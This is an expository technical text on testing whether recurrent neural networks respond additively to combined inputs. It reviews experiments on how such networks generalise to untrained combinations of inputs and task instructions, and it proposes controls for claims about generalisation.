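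Better training methods may change how nonlinear networks compare with linear ones. In *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026), a Transformer first supplies a target memory for each step, and the recurrent network learns each one-step update separately. After a short second phase of training, these networks did better on small language and image tasks than networks trained with backpropagation through time. The comparison did not include linear recurrences.

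### Testing one layer and the whole model

The paired-input test applies directly to a single recurrent layer isolated from the model, because its inputs are vectors that the experimenter can add. To find the source of a residual, the experimenter can record the matrices A(x(t)) in the baseline run and use them in all four runs. Any residual that remains comes from how the layer writes or reads its state. In the one-unit example, using the baseline matrices fixes A at 1 and removes the residual.

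Words cannot be added, so the experimenter has to test a whole language model by substituting them. They pick two positions in a sentence and two words for each, such as "very" or "not" followed by "good" or "bad", and run all four combinations. D is the same difference of differences used for motion and colour in the monkey experiment, computed from the model's scores before the softmax.

The whole model can be non-additive even if every recurrent layer is additive, as in the delay-task networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU on the output. Normalisation, which most language models apply between layers, can also make the model non-additive. If it rescales every nonzero vector to length 1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass through unchanged, but their sum, (1, 1), becomes (0.71, 0.71), so D = −0.29 in each coordinate.

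A later operation can also turn a layer's non-additive response into an additive output. In the one-unit gate, 1 − h₂ = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). If the next operation computes −log(1 − h₂), the output is −log(1 − x₁) − log(1 − x₂), a sum of separate effects. For two inputs of 0.5, D = −0.25 at the layer but D = 0 at the output.

Some computations require different types of layers to work together, so testing each layer separately would not reveal them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a task in which a model must follow a series of updates to a pointer and then retrieve the item at the final position. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model that combines Gated DeltaNet layers with attention can solve this task, but a model with only one of these layer types cannot.

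To find out how much a recurrent layer contributes inside a working model, one can record the input sequences it receives in the four runs, u₀, u_a, u_b and u_ab. Earlier layers may already have made these non-additive. Let F be the layer's response to a sequence. Its total residual then splits into two parts:

- The layer's own interaction is F(u_a + u_b − u₀) − F(u_a) − F(u_b) + F(u₀).
- The inherited part is F(u_ab) − F(u_a + u_b − u₀).

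If all of a layer's matrices are fixed, the first part is always zero, so the whole residual comes from earlier layers. In other layers, the split is informative only if the constructed sequence u_a + u_b − u₀ resembles the layer's usual inputs.

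## What untrained input combinations show about generalisation

The paired-input test measures how a trained network responds to two inputs together, but it does not show whether the response is correct. This matters most for an untrained combination, a combined input absent from training although its components were trained. Suppose the network's responses to no input, to a and to b all match their targets exactly. Its error on the combination is then

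R(a+b) − y*(a+b) = D − D*,

where D* = y*(a+b) − y*(a) − y*(b) + y*(0) is the residual of the targets, whose size is V. An additive response is therefore correct only if the task's own rule is additive. For exclusive-or, D* is −2, so a network that is exact on the single inputs and adds them gives 2 instead of 0.

### Sum, average, winner or new state

Suppose a network moves a cursor 4 units right for pattern a and 2 units up for pattern b, and leaves it at the origin when there is no input. The table shows four ways the network might respond to both patterns together.

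| Response to both | Output | D | A task in which this is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | Making both movements |
| Average | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | Combining two equally reliable estimates of one position |
| One component wins | (4, 0) | (0, −2) | Obeying the more urgent of two commands |
| New state | (−3, 0), for example | (−7, −2) | Treating two keys pressed together as a third command |

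An additive response to an untrained combination of inputs does not show that the network has learned a rule of addition. Nearly any network adds weak inputs, and a network that handles two inputs in separate units adds them by default.

A network can average two inputs because each lowers the gain for the other, without weighting them by reliability. Adding noise to one input distinguishes this from reliability weighting, which would give the noisy input less weight. Single trials need checking too, because the mean output is also (2, 1) if the network responds only to a in half the trials and only to b in the other half.

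When a network responds to a combined input much as it does to one component alone, the cause may be competition between attractors or simply a difference in input strength. Gradually strengthening the other component helps to distinguish these causes, because competition between attractors usually produces an abrupt switch in the response.

A new state is the hardest response to interpret, because it may be the right answer to a rule such as AND or a state that training never shaped. O'Hagan, Keane and Flynn (2025), in *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer*, studied the second possibility in random networks with a trained readout. After training to reproduce one pattern of motion, a network sometimes settled into a different one, which they call an untrained attractor. Because tanh units keep the state bounded, a network that fails to reproduce the learned motion must end up in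 some other bounded behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a network to produce one motion when every unit had a bias of b and another when the bias was −b. At intermediate biases, which blend the two cues, untrained attractors can appear.

The test patterns a and b should evoke responses that differ in size or direction. If each produces an output of 1 on the same channel, the combined input will also produce 1 whether the network averages the two responses or reproduces only one of them.

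### Why training leaves the response open

A small network shows how little training on single inputs may determine. Let its output be

y = x₁ + x₂ + w max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0),

and train it to give 0 for no input and 1 for either input alone. The ReLU unit is silent in all three cases, so every value of w fits perfectly. For both inputs together, the output is 2 + w and D is w. The network adds if w = 0, gives 1 if w = −1, and computes exclusive-or if w = −2.

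Training does not determine which of these values w takes, because a silent unit has no effect on the error. The gradient of the error with respect to w is therefore zero, and w keeps its random starting value. A penalty on the size of the weights would shrink w to zero and make the network additive, even though the task provides no evidence for addition.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the differences between larger networks trained on the same task. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: storing bits, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking position. Within each task, they stopped training at about the same error. They then doubled the delay in the comparison task and the trial length in the other three, and measured how widely the networks'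 errors varied. The table shows how four changes affected the differences between networks.

| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

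Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal responses instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Stronger feature learning made the networks more alike on the trained task but less alike on longer trials, so similar dynamics during training do not guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. Longer trials are not combined inputs, so these results do not show how much networks differ in their responses to combinations. The same measure of spread could be applied to D.

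Agreement between networks can be misleading too. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 standard networks on each of three tasks, using ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. One task required adding up whichever of two signals a context cue selected, and all 40 networks learned the same kind of solution to it. A linear map could predict any network's activity from any other's almost perfectly.

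Qian and Pehlevan then trained further networks with a penalty on how well their activity could predict a standard network's. They applied the penalty only to activity that the readout ignores, because two networks that solve the same task must have similar outputs. The new networks stored information in oscillations instead of fixed points. They were usually somewhat less accurate than standard networks under the training conditions, but some were more accurate under unusual conditions. When the task was to remember an angle, one alternative network was much more accurate than the standard networks if noise was high and the memory period took up most of the trial, but much less accurate if the memory period was short.

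Forty networks can therefore agree on an untrained combination because the training method favours one solution, even if the task allows others. Such agreement would be evidence about the training method as well as the task.

### Joining two separately trained networks

Combining learned parts can require an interaction between them even when the correct answer is a sum. In *Composing computational primitives in recurrent neural networks*, Di Bernardo et al. (2025) used a task in which the durations of two stimuli give the x and y coordinates of a movement. They first trained low-rank networks to process one coordinate each, then built a joint network by summing the connection matrices of two such networks and a term for global inhibition.

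With weak inhibition, the joint network processed each coordinate as the original networks had, but did not combine the coordinates into a vector. With stronger inhibition, it produced the vector sum. The two learned parts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from a connection strength that neither part had learned.

Adding connection matrices is different from adding responses. In a linear network, two steps of the joint recurrence multiply the state by

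(W₁ + W₂)² = W₁² + W₂² + W₁W₂ + W₂W₁.

If the parts use directions that do not overlap, the last two terms vanish and the parts evolve independently. In a nonlinear network, the parts still affect each other through the gain of the units they share. Inhibition changes this interaction, so a correct sum at the output is not evidence that the parts do not interact.

### Second pulses in logic networks

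Networks trained on logical functions show which responses to new combinations follow from the task and which vary between networks. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) trained tanh networks, mostly with 50 units, on tasks including AND, OR and exclusive-or. Each training trial contained a pulse on one input, simultaneous pulses on both, or no pulse. More than 20 networks learned each task from each of two kinds of initial weights.

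Jarne then tested the trained networks with a second stimulus later in the trial, which they had never received during training. The table shows the results for AND, where the output should go high only if both inputs receive a pulse.

| Output after the first stimulus | Second stimulus | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low, after one pulse | One pulse | Low |
| Low, after one pulse | Pulses on both inputs | High |
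| High, after both pulses | Pulses on both inputs | High |
| High, after both pulses | One pulse | Depends on the network |
| Low, after one pulse | One negative pulse | Low |
| Low, after one pulse | Negative pulses on both inputs | Negative |
| High, after both pulses | One or two negative pulses | Depends on the network |

The first row rules out the possibility that these networks simply counted pulses and went high at two, because they responded to two pulses only when the pulses coincided. In the fourth row, the training data do not determine the response, and it varies between networks. One AND network returned to a low output when a single pulse followed a pair.

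The negative pulses are harder to interpret because all the training pulses were positive. They test an unfamiliar sequence and an unfamiliar input range at the same time.

Networks with the same output also had different hidden states. After a single pulse, an AND network's output could stay at zero because the units' activity died away, settled at non-zero values that cancelled in the readout, or kept oscillating in a way that cancelled. In the oscillating case, combining two single pulses can give an additive output but a non-additive hidden state. The output is zero after either pulse or both, so its D is zero. The hidden state can be non-additive because tanh limits the oscillation to the same size after two pulses as after one, while the sum of two separate oscillations generally has a different size.

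Some untrained combinations have no correct response. In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, Jarne and Laje (2019) trained a network to store one bit. A pulse on the "set" input made the bit 1, and a pulse on the "reset" input made it 0. Jarne and Laje excluded simultaneous set and reset pulses from training because the task does not define an answer for them.

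An additive response to this pair would be odd because it would always reverse the stored bit, which neither pulse does on its own. If the bit starts at 0, set alone gives 1, reset alone gives 0 and no pulse gives 0, so the additive prediction is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the bit starts at 1, the prediction is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A network that always ends at 1 after the pair, or always at 0, is no less correct, so testing this pair shows a network's tendencies but not whether it generalises well.

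### New mixtures of chaotic signals

Some networks are trained on mixtures from the start, which changes what a test with new mixtures means. Lu and Bassett (2018), in *Invertible generalized synchronization*, gave a random network of 2,000 tanh units the sum of two chaotic signals, one from the Lorenz system and one from the Rössler system. Each signal had three components, so the network received three numbers at each moment and had to output six. They trained only the readout, with the two original signals as targets. Given the sum of two new trajectories, the network produced outputs that settled close to the correct signals after a short initial period.

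Recovering six numbers from three is possible because the network also uses past inputs. Together, the two chaotic systems form one system with a six-dimensional state. If the effect of the network's starting state fades, its activity comes to depend only on the state of this combined system. If different states of the combined system also produce different activity, the activity contains enough information to recover both signals. Lu and Bassett explain that this is likely when the network has many more units than the input system has dimensions and small differences in the network's starting state die away.

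The experiment shows generalisation only to new trajectories, because every training input was already a Lorenz signal plus a Rössler signal at the same relative strength. Untrained kinds of input would be either signal alone, the sum of two Lorenz signals, or a mixture in which one signal is twice as strong. A good result on new mixtures of the trained kind does not predict the response to any of these.

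A network can also separate the signals correctly with D = 0. Suppose its Lorenz output is the Lorenz signal when the input is either the mixture or the Lorenz signal alone, and zero when the input is the Rössler signal alone. These responses add, but that would not make the network linear. A fixed linear filter treats equal frequencies alike whichever system they come from, so it cannot completely separate signals whose frequencies overlap.

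### Two learned time intervals

Experiments on timing show why it matters which quantity is averaged. Raphan, Dorokhin and Delamater (2019), in *Modeling Interval Timing by Recurrent Neural Nets*, trained 16 rats to press a lever for food. The first press after 5 seconds earned food during a tone, and the first press after 30 seconds earned food during a flashing light. Some trials gave no reward and continued for 80 seconds, so the experimenters could see when the rats pressed most often. After ten blocks of training, they added unrewarded trials with the tone and light together. The table shows the averages for the 15 rats whose pressing had a clear peak.

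| Stimulus | Time of peak pressing | Width of the peak at half its height |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 4.7 s | 9.1 s |
| Light | 26.1 s | 40.6 s |
| Both | 16.2 s | 35.9 s |

When both stimuli were presented together, the rats' pressing rate had one broad peak at 16.2 seconds, between the peaks for the two stimuli alone. Adding or averaging the two single-stimulus curves of pressing rate over time would have left a sharp peak near 5 seconds. The compound response is therefore new if R is the rate of pressing at each moment. If R is the time of the peak, the response is close to an average, since the two single-stimulus peak times average 15.4 seconds.

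The recurrent model that Raphan and colleagues fitted to these data shows the same difference. Each stimulus drives its own pair of tanh units, one promoting a response and one suppressing it. The outputs of the two pairs, T for the tone and F for the light, enter a final linear unit:

x(n+1) = 0.9 x(n) + 0.1 [T(n) + F(n)].

They fitted the tone weights to the tone data and the light weights to the light data, and both fits were very close. Because the two circuits meet only at a linear unit and the model starts from zero, D for the tone and light is exactly zero, so the model predicted the sum of its separate responses. This sum rose almost as fast as the response to the tone, peaked too early and exceeded the rats' actual rate of pressing.

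To correct this, Raphan and colleagues added "saliency functions" that operate only when both stimuli are present. These functions limit the strength of each circuit's signal and cut it off once the circuit's suppressing unit passes a threshold. The fit improved greatly, but they had adjusted the limits and thresholds by trial and error using the rats' responses to both stimuli. The model therefore shows that such an interaction can describe the averaging, but it doesn't show that a network trained on the separate intervals would produce it.

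Animals also respond to such a pair in ways other than averaging. The tone always signalled the short interval because averaging had been more likely with this arrangement in earlier experiments. In other work cited by Raphan and colleagues, the effect also varied with the probability of reward.

### Adding and subtracting task instructions

The inputs that tell a network which task to perform can also form untrained combinations. In a 2019 experiment, neuroscientists trained networks of 256 units on 20 cognitive tasks. Each task had its own rule input, and exactly one was on during each training trial. After training, they turned on several rule inputs at once and gave some negative values.

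The network responds in the direction of a stimulus in the Go task and in the opposite direction in Anti. In the delayed versions, it must remember the stimulus before responding. If the difference between Delayed Go and Go represents memory, adding that difference to Anti should give Delayed Anti. The same reasoning applies to decisions that depend on one of two sensory channels (Context 1 and Context 2 in the table) and to tasks that require comparing two stimuli by direction or by category.

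| Rule inputs | Intended task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anti + Delayed Go − Go | Delayed Anti | Performed well |
| Anti + Delayed Go | Delayed Anti | Failed |
| Anti | Delayed Anti | Failed |
| Delayed Context 2 + Context 1 − Context 2 | Delayed Context 1 | Performed well |
| Match category + Non-match direction − Non-match category | Match direction | Failed |

The results for Delayed Anti and Delayed Context 1 are medians over 40 networks. The successful combinations have coefficients of 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. Any effect common to all rule inputs therefore counts once, as in training. In Anti + Delayed Go, it counts twice. This combination may have failed because the Go component has to be removed, or only because the total rule input was too strong. Setting both inputs to 0.5 would help separate these explanations. The combination for the matching task also failed, although its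 coefficients sum to 1, which shows that a correct total is not enough.

The networks had already trained on Delayed Anti and Delayed Context 1 using those tasks' own rule inputs, so only the combination of instructions was new. Their success shows that training arranged some of the instructions additively. It does not show that the networks could perform a task they had never learned.

The hidden states showed a similar arrangement. The researchers averaged each task's activity over all stimuli near the end of the stimulus period. The step from Go to Delayed Go was very similar to the step from Anti to Delayed Anti, so D for these averages was small, at least in the two directions with the most variance.

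This does not make the whole network additive, because the rule must reverse the effect of the stimulus, as with the pairs of opposite tasks in the almost-linear networks. Averaging activity over stimuli can hide this interaction.

Other experiments on the same kind of network tested new tasks more directly. Networks that had trained on Go, Delayed Go and Anti learned Delayed Anti much faster than networks that had trained on context tasks. They could learn it even when only the weights from the rule inputs could change. One network that was taught tasks one after another did well on three decision tasks before it had trained on them. This result is closer to generalisation without practice, but it is a single example.

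### Shared motifs and competition between tasks

Later work suggests why some tasks recombine well. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks and looked for dynamics that several tasks had in common. A motif is a pattern of dynamics that the network uses whenever a task requires a particular operation. One example is a set of fixed points that stores a direction. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, the analysis works well for these tasks because their external inputs are constant within each phase of a trial, so researchers can find the fixed points for each phase and see how they change when the input does.

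According to The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, deleting a group of units harmed only the tasks that relied on the motifs in that group. Networks with relevant earlier training reused their motifs to learn a similar new task, while networks without it learned less easily and gave variable results. Recombining motifs this way does not require an additive response, because the instruction can change the network's fixed points and therefore how it responds to the same stimulus.

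Preventing a network from learning new dynamics can test whether it is recombining old ones. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) used a recurrent network together with a separate model that infers which context applies at each stage of a task. After training on three tasks, the recurrent weights stayed fixed and only the context model could learn. For the new task, the context model had to put the familiar stages of fixation, stimulus, memory and opposite response into a new order. Accuracy reached about 83 per cent within 40 trials on average. Because the recurrent weights were fixed, the existing dynamics were sufficient for this performance, but the context model still had practice on the new task.

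*Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) describes a model with a similar separation built into its architecture. Its modules learn individual computations, and a gating network learns when each module should be active. Because the model is designed to recombine these modules, its success is weaker evidence that ordinary training produces the same ability.

Sharing units also creates interference. *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection* (Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar, 2026) analysed networks whose connection matrix is a weighted sum of low-rank parts, one for each task. In one example, the first part alone produced an oscillation and the second alone had two stable states. When the parts were combined, activity at first followed both patterns. The growing oscillation then lowered the shared gain until the two stable states disappeared.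 Giving the second part the larger weight reversed the outcome.

In this theory, one component dominates, whereas Di Bernardo found that stronger inhibition led to a vector sum. Inhibition alone cannot explain the difference, because Marschall and colleagues also saw one task dominate in networks stabilised by recurrent inhibition. Their result that no more than one task can dominate depends on connection patterns drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and networks designed or trained for a joint task can have other patterns.

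Once their model had enough tasks, no task dominated and activity became chaotic. Small changes to the strength of one task's connections could then select that task and suppress the others. The model has no external inputs, and reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked whether inputs could also switch between tasks. The 20-task networks show that trained networks can switch tasks using rule inputs. The theory assumes that tasks share no components, so it describes interference between tasks but not the reuse of motifs.

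### Controls for claims about generalisation

A combination can be unfamiliar only because it is too strong. Running one pattern at double strength (2a) is a useful check, in addition to halving both patterns as in the paired-input test. If the network fails on 2a in the same way as on a + b, the failure is probably due to the input's strength and not to the combination.

When the patterns use separate channels, each channel can stay within its training range while the units receive more total input than they did in training. The experimenter can check for this by recording the hidden states during training trials and measuring how far each state in the combined run is from the nearest recorded state. If the distance is large, the test is probing a part of the state space that training may never have shaped.

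A second network, trained on both the single inputs and the combinations, shows whether the architecture can learn the combinations. If it also fails, the first network's failure may reflect too few units or poor optimisation instead of poor generalisation. Further networks could learn different rules, with one group learning that two inputs require the sum and another that they require the average. If both groups succeed and remain equally accurate on single inputs, the single inputs do not determine the rule. The response of a network trained only on single inputs then shows which rule the training method favours.

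Several random seeds are necessary, and the results should include D for every network. If half the networks have D = 1 and half have D = −1, the average is zero although none is additive. If all 20 networks tested give the sum, up to 14 per cent of networks trained the same way could still do something else, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit applies only to the chosen training method. Changing the initial weight scale, the network size and the penalties tests whether the result depends on that method, and a penalty on similarity can reveal solutions that new seeds would not.

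The strength of the evidence also depends on which combinations are left out of training. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) examines networks that must infer a new artificial grammar from a few examples. It treats success as behavioural evidence of composition only if the network still applies the rules when the examples have structures beyond those it met in training. If accuracy falls, the earlier success depended on familiar structures. Similarly, a network trained on 14 of the 15 possible pairs of six patterns may handle the last pair because it resembles the others. Leaving out all five pairs that contain one particular pattern is a stricter test. The random split of commands in the SCAN experiments was closer to leaving out a single pair.

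The hidden state and the output should be tested separately through the end of the trial, because a residual in the hidden state may not affect the output until later. In the angle-memory task that Qian and Pehlevan studied, standard networks store the angle in directions that don't affect the output, then rotate it into directions that do when the response is due. A test that ended during the memory period could give D = 0 at the output even if two stimuli had already interacted in memory.
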